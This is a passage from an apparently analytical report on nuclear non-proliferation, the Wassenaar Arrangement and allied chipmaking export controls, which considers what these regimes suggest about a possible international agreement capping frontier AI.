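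| Review conference | Result | Main commitment or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreed document | The five promised an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals |
| 2005 | No agreement | Disputes over the agenda and over whether the promises of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | Agreed document | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement | A proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone |
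| 2022 | No agreement | References to Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station |
| 2026 | No agreement | A paragraph on Iran |

The 2026 review conference lasted four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put the eight-page final draft to the members because he could see they would not agree. He said more than one section had caused difficulties but singled out a sentence in paragraph 15, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet called a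 third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the conference.

These failures are weaker evidence of resentment among the non-nuclear members than they appear. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. Nuclear-weapon states also did much of the blocking. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, Russia blocked it in 2022, and in 2026 neither the United States nor Iran would give way. Only the 2015 dispute was mainly about an exemption, because Egypt and its allies were trying to end Israel's special position. Egypt had walked out of a preparatory meeting over the same issue in 2013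 but stayed in the treaty.

The best-organised protest was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. It bans its members from possessing nuclear weapons or hosting those of others. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did all their allies except the Netherlands, which took part and then voted against the treaty.

The supporters of the ban were dissatisfied with the slow pace of disarmament, but they responded by accepting a second set of restrictions on themselves. Conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment gave less when others gave less, whereas the governments with the strongest complaint promised more, and none of them left the NPT to do it. They gave up little by promising this, because they had no nuclear weapons and mostly did not want any.

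### North Korea leaves and Iran threatens to

The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea still counts as one, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that one more day was enough. Other governments have never settled whether this was lawful, so the count of members remains uncertain.

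North Korea complained of unfairness. It accused the inspectors of serving the United States and described American military exercises as preparation for nuclear war. But by 1993 the IAEA had found that North Korea's declaration of how much plutonium it had made did not match the evidence, and by 2002 American officials had accused it of secretly enriching uranium. It tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea had apparently been breaking the treaty's rules for years before it left, so pretext fits its case better than any other explanation, though its fear of an American attack may well have been real.

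Of the treaty's current members, Iran has come closest to leaving. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending inspectors' access until the sites were secure. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the IAEA's board urged Iran that November to apply safeguards fully, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a month later a member of the Iranian parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty. The Guardian Council could veto the bill even if parliament passed it.

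By November, calls to reconsider membership had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that Ebrahim Azizi, who heads parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that members had registered several withdrawal bills and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. The leaders had not yet agreed. Two weeks earlier, the foreign ministry had said that Iran remained committed to the treaty, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

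Iran is therefore still a member, but inspectors can enter only the Bushehr power station. Nobody outside the country can verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran has enriched to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach the 90% usual in weapons. Before the review conference, VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, warned that inspectors could permanently lose their knowledge of this material. Most Western governments regard the restrictions as non-compliance. Iran replies that no country could be expected to allow normal inspections while others are bombing the sites. Its officials also fear that inspectors' findings would help the United States and Israel choose targets.

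Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked what Iran gained from a treaty in which "bullying parties" denied it the treaty's benefits and also attacked its facilities, according to *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Iranians are probably angry that one of the attackers, Israel, has nuclear weapons and has never accepted the treaty's limits.

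But the inequality is as old as the treaty, which Iran ratified in 1970, and Iran's threats to withdraw have followed attacks and economic pressure. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that withdrawal would depend on American behaviour. He has since said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumed. Both conditions are about security rather than disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states or Israel's position.

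Iran has also been reluctant to accept the consequences of leaving the treaty. Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought threatening to leave was more useful to Iran than leaving. Giving three months' notice would allow Israel and the United States time to prepare another attack, and withdrawal could complicate Russia's work at Bushehr. By staying in and restricting inspections, Iran also keeps others guessing about its intentions. So far, its resentment has not been strong enough to override these calculations.

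### Does slow disarmament weaken non-proliferation?

Unfairness could damage the treaty even if no member leaves. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argued in 2013 that the treaty's legitimacy depends on whether members see its terms and procedures as just, and that members who feel cheated are less willing to help strengthen it. Harald Müller, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, has also treated the treaty's recurring disputes as conflicts about justice. He argues that governments disagree partly because they have different ideas of what each side owes the other, so a compromise on wording can't satisfy them for long.

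Brazil's conduct partly supports this argument. In its national defence strategy of December 2008, Brazil said it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. The main addition was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Brazil has still not signed it. However, Brazil also wanted to keep the design of its uranium centrifuges secret and was planning a nuclear-powered submarine, so it had practical reasons to limit inspectors' access, though its objection may also have been sincere.

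Jeffrey Knopf examined the connection more systematically in the journal *International Security* in 2012. Supporters of what he called the linkage argument say that progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation. Governments might reciprocate, feel bound by a stronger norm against the weapons, or find it harder to justify a refusal to their own citizens. But disarmament might have no effect, because states decide about nuclear weapons mainly on grounds of security, or it might backfire, if an ally that relied on American nuclear weapons saw them disappearing and built its own. Knopf concluded that a link probably exists but that its effect is modest.

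Matthew Kroenig tested the link statistically in 2016. He compared the size of the American nuclear arsenal since 1945 with three kinds of behaviour by other countries:

- whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
- whether suppliers gave them sensitive nuclear assistance
- how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council

After allowing for other influences such as security threats, he found no significant relationship between the American arsenal and any of them.

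This is evidence against the strongest version of the linkage argument, in which every cut in warheads leads to some restraint elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about resentment. The size of the American arsenal is the same for every other country in a given year, so the test can't easily separate its effect from anything else that changed over time. Warheads may also be the wrong measure. The United States cut its stockpile by more than 80% between the late 1960s and 2009, but the distinction between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else remained just as sharp, so a government that objects to the distinction has no reason to be pleased by the cuts.

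Liviu Horovitz argued in 2015 that the treaty will not collapse, noting that commentators had wrongly predicted its end for decades. In his account, most members gain from having neighbours without nuclear weapons and would lose that benefit if the treaty failed, while the few powerful states that gain most from it have the means to reward or punish the rest. If he is right, members should complain often but rarely leave, which is what has happened. The weakness of his argument is that a treaty can look stable until a major member leaves, just as replacing one person in Granovetter's crowd changed the outcome.

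In a 2021 article in *Survival*, Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer urged non-nuclear states to abandon the NPT and rely on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They argued that the NPT makes the weapons of the five nuclear states it recognizes look legitimate, and that continued membership removes any pressure on those states to disarm. They considered collective withdrawal the strongest sanction available to the non-nuclear majority.

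This proposal would hurt the members that withdrew, because it would release their neighbours from the NPT's obligations. The five nuclear-weapon states would lose only a promise they have been slow to keep. The ban treaty could replace some of those obligations, but only among the states that joined it. No government has taken up the idea. This doesn't prove that governments think the present terms are fair, because members may judge a treaty unjust and still prefer it to having none.

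### How India got its waiver

India refused to sign the treaty in 1968, and Indian officials later described its distinction between states as nuclear apartheid. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like Wassenaar, the group is not based on a treaty. Its members follow guidelines that they adopt by consensus, and each issues its own licences.

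In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on the rule that they later waived for India. A member could sell reactors or nuclear fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state had placed *all* its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons plants to inspectors. The rule was also part of the NPT's bargain, because the 1995 package said that new supply contracts should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

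President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in July 2005 that the United States would seek civilian nuclear trade with India. The Bush administration wanted a closer partner in Asia as China grew stronger, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. The other eight, along with the weapons plants, would stay closed to inspectors.

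The Suppliers Group then had 45 members, any of which could have blocked the change. At a first meeting in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon, and to exclude equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which can serve a weapons programme directly. The meeting ended without agreement.

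The group met again in September, and American officials, including Bush, lobbied the remaining governments. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing. By then only a few members still held out, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, and China had raised late doubts. On 6 September every member let the waiver through. The text referred to India's promises and provided for consultations if something went wrong, but did not require members to stop trading with India after a test.

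The holdouts' behaviour supports part of the resentment explanation. None of the six was India's rival or stood to lose much business to it, yet they objected strongly. If only commercial interests mattered, they would have been indifferent. They may have been less concerned with equal treatment than with the precedent, since small countries without nuclear weapons benefit from strict rules about who may get them. But whatever their motive, it was not strong enough to make them use the veto that the rules plainly gave them, when doing so meant opposing the United States with only two or three other countries on their side.

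### What critics predicted and what followed

Critics in the United States and elsewhere predicted that the exemption would do several kinds of damage. Members of the NPT would ask why they had renounced nuclear weapons if India could keep its weapons and still take part in nuclear trade. Other governments would conclude that a country that tested a bomb would be forgiven if it waited long enough. China would claim a similar exemption for Pakistan. Imported fuel for India's power stations would free its own scarce uranium for bombs.

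The waiver for India is the closest this history comes to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition while leaving most others alone. It suddenly made the rules less equal on a known date, and the treaty's members knew about it. The experiment is rough because no one can observe what would have happened without the waiver, and because India had never belonged to the treaty. President Obama's April 2009 speech in Prague, which committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, may also have offset some of the resentment.

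No member left the treaty after the waiver. The review conference of May 2010, the first after the waiver, was one of the few to agree on a final document, which repeated the principle that new supply contracts should require full safeguards. The exporters among the members had suspended that rule for India 20 months earlier. No additional country has built nuclear weapons since, although Iran has moved closer to being able to.

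India's case therefore gives little support to the signal explanation. There is no good evidence that any government acted on the inference it might have drawn from India's success, that testing a bomb would do it less harm than it had thought. That success was hard to copy because India was a large democracy that the United States wanted as a partner. Iran and North Korea could see that they would not get the same offer.

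The prediction about bombs is difficult to assess. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. This growth is consistent with the prediction, but Pakistan's estimated arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170 over the same period without a waiver. Access to foreign uranium may have made India's expansion easier, but it does not seem to have made it faster than Pakistan's.

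China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the critics' best evidence. In October 2008, about six weeks after the waiver, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would help build two more reactors at Chashma, where it had already built one and was building another. Pakistan did not have full safeguards, so most members of the Suppliers Group thought the sale broke the guidelines. China replied that it had promised the reactors in an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. It later sold Pakistan two much larger reactors near Karachi and agreed to build a fifth at Chashma. The other members complained but did not stop the sales.

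China would probably have sold Pakistan the reactors even without the waiver for India. It had been supplying Pakistan since the early 1990s, the two countries had discussed further reactors before 2008, and Pakistan was a close partner against India. The waiver was therefore largely a pretext, though China did not rely on it officially. But it weakened the position of those who objected to the sale. American diplomats had just persuaded 44 other governments to suspend the rule for a friendly country, so they could not very convincingly demand that China apply it to Pakistan.

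Exporters had not always followed the rule before the waiver. Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station in 2001 over the objections of most other members, claiming the shipment was necessary for safety. The waiver made such sales legal in 2008. Firms from every member could use the exemption, as with the China Green Line in COCOM, and this may be the main reason the exporters accepted it. France, Russia and others signed agreements with India within months. Australia, which had refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, reversed its policy in 2011. American firms gained least at first, because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims for accidents.

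Pakistan made the most forceful protest. In 2009 it began to block negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, and its diplomats cited the exemption for India as a reason. They had a serious military argument, since such a treaty would have fixed Pakistan's stocks at a lower level than India's while India was gaining access to foreign fuel. This fits the arms-control version of the lost-sales explanation. Pakistan, like India, was outside the NPT, so it couldn't leave in protest, but it helped prevent a new agreement.

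India applied to join the Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. China insisted that any new member first join the NPT, or at least that the group agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty. Several other members, including some that had resisted India's exemption in 2008, also wanted general criteria instead of another exemption for one country. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, circulated a draft that would have let India in if it promised not to block Pakistan. The members did not agree on the draft, and in the years that followed they admitted neither country.

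China was defending equal treatment after ignoring the same group's rules to supply Pakistan, so the principle probably mattered little to Beijing. India's rivalry with China and Pakistan is enough to explain China's position. But the smaller members' request for criteria was reasonable. A rule that any country could in theory satisfy would have been easier to defend than a decision about India alone, even if only India could have satisfied it.

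In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which Article IV does not require. In exchange, the United States promised not to give any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms, and to let the Emirates reopen the agreement if it did. The Emirates accepted stricter terms than India's only months after India received its waiver, apparently because they compared themselves with their neighbours.

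### What held members in, and whether AI would have it

The simplest reason for the treaty's survival is that most members never wanted nuclear weapons. Countries that join a treaty are often those that would have complied anyway, so in a 2016 statistical study Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated each country's general willingness to accept such commitments and adjusted for it. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment can't capture every private motive, but the result suggests that the treaty had some effect of its own.

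Security guarantees mattered a great deal to the countries that might have wanted weapons. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them with its own. The United States also used its alliances to apply pressure. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 while secretly working towards a weapon, and in 1976 it dropped a plan to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France after Washington threatened the alliance on which its defence depended.

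Security guarantees don't fully explain why countries stay in the treaty. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and received political assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Few countries have more reason to feel cheated by the nuclear bargain, but Ukraine has stayed in the treaty, presumably because it depends on Western support and building a bomb during a war would be slow and dangerous.

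Inspections helped by reducing the fear that a neighbour was cheating. They work fairly well because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh, seal and sample both. The treaty's members also gave up little of economic value. Article IV left them free to generate electricity from nuclear reactors, and a country could grow just as rich without a bomb.

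An agreement capping frontier AI would have some of these supports and lack others. The United States and its partners could pressure members through their control of advanced chips, much as Washington once used its control over reactor fuel. Inspectors could count chips, but no agency comparable to the IAEA exists to do this. An inventory also would not reveal that someone had copied a finished model, because copying leaves nothing missing.

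Security guarantees would transfer least well to AI. An ally could promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack on a country that had renounced the bomb, which gave that country much of the protection of having its own arsenal. A similar promise might deter an attack that used AI, but it would not provide the scientific and commercial benefits of a more capable model. Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate, because the same model may write software for a bank and for an air force. A country that accepted a lower compute cap than its rivals could therefore lose income as well as power, and the NPT's survival is weak evidence that it would tolerate both losses.

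## The Wassenaar Arrangement and national discretion, 1996 to 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five of its members from its ban on nuclear weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, has a common control list but lets each government decide which sales to allow, so a member needs no exemption to sell a listed good. If exemptions were the main source of resentment in COCOM, there should have been much less resentment under Wassenaar.

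### A common list without common licences

After agreeing to close COCOM, its members kept applying its lists at home while they negotiated a replacement. They brought in neutral countries that had cooperated with COCOM, such as Sweden and Switzerland, and in September 1995 they admitted Russia and four other countries from the former Soviet bloc. The first full meeting, in April 1996, broke off without agreement, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). It resumed in July, and 33 founding members approved the rules.

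The Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia, so it could hardly target Russia. Under its rules, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons. In 1998 the members adopted a set of non-binding questions to help governments recognise these accumulations, including whether a country is buying more than it is likely to need.

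Members commit to controlling every item on the list, which they can change only by consensus. But each government has "sole responsibility" for approving or refusing a particular sale. The duty to control listed items is also weaker for some members. According to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a reference to help them choose what to control, and France had the same reservation until 2009.

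### Selling what another member has refused

Suppose a member refuses on 1 March to license the export of an advanced laser to a company in a country outside the arrangement. If the laser is on the Sensitive List, a shorter list of more important dual-use goods, the member must tell the others by 30 April. It names the company, describes the intended use and gives its reason for refusing.

The refusal doesn't oblige other members to refuse. If a second member approves essentially the same sale on 1 June, it has until 31 July to tell the others, by which time the laser may already be in use. The arrangement's text requires only this notice, although Casey describes a duty to consult the refusing member before approving the sale.

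The duty to give notice also has large gaps:

- It lapses three years after the refusal.
- It doesn't apply to ordinary dual-use goods, which make up the rest of the list. Members report refusals of these only as totals, twice a year.
- It covers only sales to countries outside the arrangement, so a member that refused to sell to Russia would have no duty to report it.

Members also report the Sensitive List sales they approve, again twice a year. These reports give the type of goods, the quantity and the destination country, but don't have to name the buyer. All this information is confidential. A government may therefore know that another member has undercut it, but the exporter that lost the order can't confirm this.

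### From vetoes to undercutting

Under COCOM, European exporters complained that the United States could block their sales. After 1996 the loudest complaints came from Americans, who could no longer block those sales. In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the export-control regimes, partly because it had no rule against undercutting. A House committee also wanted such a rule. Casey records that John Holum, a senior State Department official, had told a Senate committee in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM".

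In 2002 GAO reported that the United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. An American refusal to export therefore did little to stop China from buying similar machines elsewhere. The American manufacturer lost the sale, and the US government couldn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

The lost-sales explanation fits this kind of complaint well. Resentment at unequal treatment is harder to find, because the United States was as free as every other member to approve the sales. It gave up the business because it considered China more dangerous than its partners did.

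A government that learns another member has undercut it might also conclude that its own refusal was excessive, and approve the next request. The notices might contain evidence of this, but they are secret, so nobody outside the governments can tell how often it has happened.

### The 2013 controls on hacking tools

Members can also implement the same entry on the list very differently. After reports that repressive governments were using Western surveillance technology during the Arab Spring, Britain and France proposed new controls. In December 2013 the members agreed to add equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", but not the intrusion software itself. The term means programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or take over its operation.

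| Date | What governments did |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Wassenaar's members agreed to the controls |
| December 2014 | The controls took effect throughout the European Union |
| May 2015 | The United States proposed its own rule on intrusion software, then withheld it after protests |
| December 2016 and 2017 | Members narrowed the controls at American request |
| October 2021 | The United States published a new rule, which took effect in March 2022 |

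The American protests came from software companies and security researchers. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often write code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and send the code to colleagues or the developer. Under the 2015 proposal, they might have needed a licence to send it abroad. The 2017 changes therefore exempted the technology that people exchange when they report flaws or respond to attacks.

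The 2021 American rule added another exemption that lets companies export most of the listed tools to most countries without a licence, but generally not to government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

European governments had discretion too. Italy applied the control on time, but it also licensed the sort of exporter that the control was meant to restrain. In 2015 it gave Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies, a general permission to export to dozens of countries. It withdrew the permission in 2016, after leaked documents revealed customers such as Sudan.

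For seven years, European firms were subject to a control that the United States had agreed to but not applied. If unequal implementation drove members to defect, some European government should have tried to suspend the control until the United States applied it, but none did. This is a fairly weak test, because American encryption rules already covered many of the same products and European companies could often get a licence. Still, the American delay had a domestic cause and doesn't seem to have spread.

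### Russia's veto

Any member of Wassenaar can block a change to the list, which left the group poorly equipped to respond when one member, Russia, launched a full-scale invasion of another, Ukraine, in 2022. The members have continued to make small updates since then. At their December 2025 meeting, they revised the entries for lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto has prevented agreement on several additions.

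Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and the United States followed in 2024 with similar national lists that included quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. To encourage others to do the same, the United States also lets American firms export many of the newly controlled goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

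The EU followed in September 2025, when the European Commission added items to the common EU list without waiting for Wassenaar. The Commission had never done this before, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025). The new list took effect on 15 November, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*.

This solution provides most of the coverage that the veto prevented, but it makes implementation more uneven. Governments acted up to two years apart, and each wrote its own version of the controls. Members that have not adopted them, and non-members that copy Wassenaar's list into their own law, may still allow the sales.

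WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European negotiators discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or to carry on without its involvement, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Formal expulsion would be difficult because the rules contain no procedure for it and decisions need consensus.

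None of the explanations for erosion neatly fits Russia's conduct. Russia could complain that an arrangement not aimed at any country now consists largely of countries trying to deny Russia technology, and some Russian officials may sincerely think this unfair. But Russia also buys the goods in question, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the list short. It is hard to judge how much the complaint matters because the members' discussions are confidential, but it is not a reaction to another member's exemption.

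### Why nobody has left

All 33 founding members still belonged to Wassenaar in December 2025, and nine other countries had joined. Ukraine has remained in the arrangement even though Russia, which invaded it, is also a member. South Korea is chairing the arrangement in 2026, and the members are due to meet in Vienna this month and mark its thirtieth anniversary. SIPRI found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle this or the other export-control regimes.

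The record offers only weak support for the criticism that Wassenaar failed because members that restricted their exports lost business to others and stopped trying to strengthen it. American complaints about undercutting began within a few years of the founding, but the United States went on proposing new controls and applying most of the agreed ones. The most serious breakdown, in 2022, was over Russia's invasion of Ukraine rather than lost business.

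A better explanation is that the arrangement never required its members to refuse any sale. Governments disagreed about China in 2002 because they had different views of the danger, and the rules gave them no reason to settle the disagreement. In terms of Granovetter's model, a discontented member also had little reason to leave, because a government that wanted to sell could do so without withdrawing or asking for permission.

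In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high compliance with a treaty may show only that the treaty requires little more than states would have done anyway. By this reasoning, Wassenaar's record of never losing a member is not much of an achievement. If its founders had insisted on COCOM's veto, the group would probably have been smaller, since America's allies were already reluctant to keep the strict controls that Washington wanted.

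The arrangement still matters, however. Many members' laws let them control little beyond what the international regimes have agreed, so a Wassenaar decision can determine whether Japan or Germany has the legal authority to control an item. Russia has blocked additions to the list and other governments have worked around its veto, which suggests that the list has practical force.

Membership also has some value as a sign of respectability. Croatia's foreign ministry says membership shows that the country has a reliable export-control system, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. Montenegro, Serbia and Albania are waiting to join. Countries seem willing to take on the work of administering export controls in return for this recognition, as long as they keep the final say over their own sales. Wassenaar probably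 survives because it requires little of its members, but membership would be worth less to them if it had no requirements.

### A proposal for a new COCOM

Members of the US Congress have called for a stricter regime since at least 1999, when a House committee investigating technology transfers to China asked for a new agreement like COCOM. The most detailed recent call comes from Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University. In the trade journal WorldECR (2022), they argued that the war in Ukraine had created an opportunity, because allies that had long said their laws did not allow controls beyond the agreed lists had changed those laws within weeks to restrict exports to Russia.

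Their proposed regime would bring together "techno-democracies", meaning democratic countries with advanced technology industries, and would work alongside Wassenaar. It would handle any ordinary arms-related control that Russia blocks, as well as matters outside Wassenaar's purpose, including China's attempts to dominate important technologies and the use of commercial products for repression.

Each member would need legal authority to restrict exports to named countries and would have to spend more on licensing and enforcement. Wolf and Weinstein suggested starting with controls that most allies already have in some form, on unlisted goods destined for military users in countries under arms embargoes.

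In return, most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from member countries. This exemption is well chosen, because American re-export licences caused more resentment in COCOM than almost anything else. It would also give governments a reason to join even if they don't share Washington's view of China.

The main objection is that such a regime would force partners to choose sides between the United States and China. A government can now restrict a machine and say, as the Dutch do, that its policy singles out no country. It could not easily say this after joining a group whose founders had named China as a reason for creating it. Lind and Mastanduno point out that European and East Asian countries have more trade with China to lose than the United States does, and less at stake in the military rivalry. The allies resisted many American controls even in COCOM,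 where conditions were more favourable.

Wolf and Weinstein accept that agreeing on China would be much harder than agreeing on Russia. They say the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but admit that it would be hard to tell a security control from a commercial one. This matters for fairness because French officials in the 1970s suspected that American controls served American companies, and their successors would have better grounds to suspect the same of a regime whose mandate included economic rivalry.

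The proposal had official support for a time. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran American export controls, said that another regime was needed because the existing ones had been built for the 1990s. Sceptics such as the trade-control specialist Scott Jones had already argued that a new institution would add little to small agreements among the countries that dominate a given technology. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had reached such an agreement on chipmaking machines a month before Estevez spoke.

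## Chipmaking machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

In January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment. Together, they could deny China nearly all of it. They never published the agreement's terms, and each government then wrote its own controls. These controls were never quite equal, and by 2026 members of the US Congress wanted to equalise them by applying American law to Dutch and Japanese companies.

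### Five companies in three countries

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. To make each layer, a factory deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto the coating, develops it, etches away the film left uncovered and inspects the result. ASML's lithography machines project the pattern. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the advanced machines for depositing and etching. Tokyo Electron also makes about nine in ten of the machines that apply and develop the coating, and the American company KLA leads in inspection. A plant that can't get one kind of machine can't make up for it by buying more of another.

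Some of these companies compete more directly than others. If Washington forbids the sale of an American etching machine, a Chinese plant may be able to buy one from a Japanese company such as Tokyo Electron instead. But no American company makes lithography machines like ASML's, so ASML's sales to China take few orders from American companies. If Americans objected only to lost sales, they should direct most of their anger at Tokyo Electron.

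The argument is now about ASML's older DUV machines, particularly the "immersion" models, which shine light through a film of water to print finer patterns. A factory can use them to make chips that would normally require EUV by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC did this for a processor that Huawei released in 2023.

### From one withheld licence to three sets of controls

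The first restriction concerned a single sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law generally covered foreign-made goods bound for China only if American content made up more than a quarter of their value, and an audit found that the machine did not meet that threshold, so they tried to persuade the Dutch government instead. During a visit to Washington in July 2019, Prime Minister Mark Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. His government soon decided not to renew the licence.

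The first complaint about unequal sacrifice in this coalition came from the Dutch company ASML and was directed at the United States. In December 2022, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told the newspaper NRC that the EUV restriction had benefited American companies selling alternative technology. He added that China accounted for about 15% of ASML's sales but 25% or more of sales at American equipment makers.

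In October 2022, before any ally had agreed to follow, the Biden administration required licences for American equipment going to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Senior officials told reporters that the controls would lose effect if other countries didn't join, and that American companies could fall behind if their foreign competitors faced no similar rules. The officials expected diplomacy to remove this inequality.

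Bloomberg reported the three-way agreement on 27 January 2023. The controls that followed overlapped without matching:

| In force from | Government | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's newer immersion machines |
| November 2023 | United States | American licences for two older ASML immersion models going to advanced Chinese plants |
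| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | New controls on foreign-made equipment, with the Netherlands and Japan exempt |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China as the target. The 2023 American rule was more intrusive than the earlier ones because it covered the two ASML models if they contained any American parts. ASML therefore needed American permission to ship a machine that the Dutch government had chosen not to control.

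The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for the same two models, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML expected no effect on its sales. This is some of the best evidence that the Dutch care about jurisdiction for its own sake, since they took on a control they hadn't wanted so that they could apply it themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the government may also have expected to approve more sales than Washington would.

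### The exemption of December 2024

The American rules of December 2024 relied on a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Because almost every advanced chipmaking machine depends on some American technology, the new version could have required US licenses for most of the world's chipmaking equipment bound for China or for certain Chinese plants.

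The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted equipment from countries that it judged to have similar controls or expected to adopt them. The Netherlands and Japan qualified, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia did not. American companies build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so the rule could cover a Lam machine built in Malaysia but not a similar Tokyo Electron machine from Japan.

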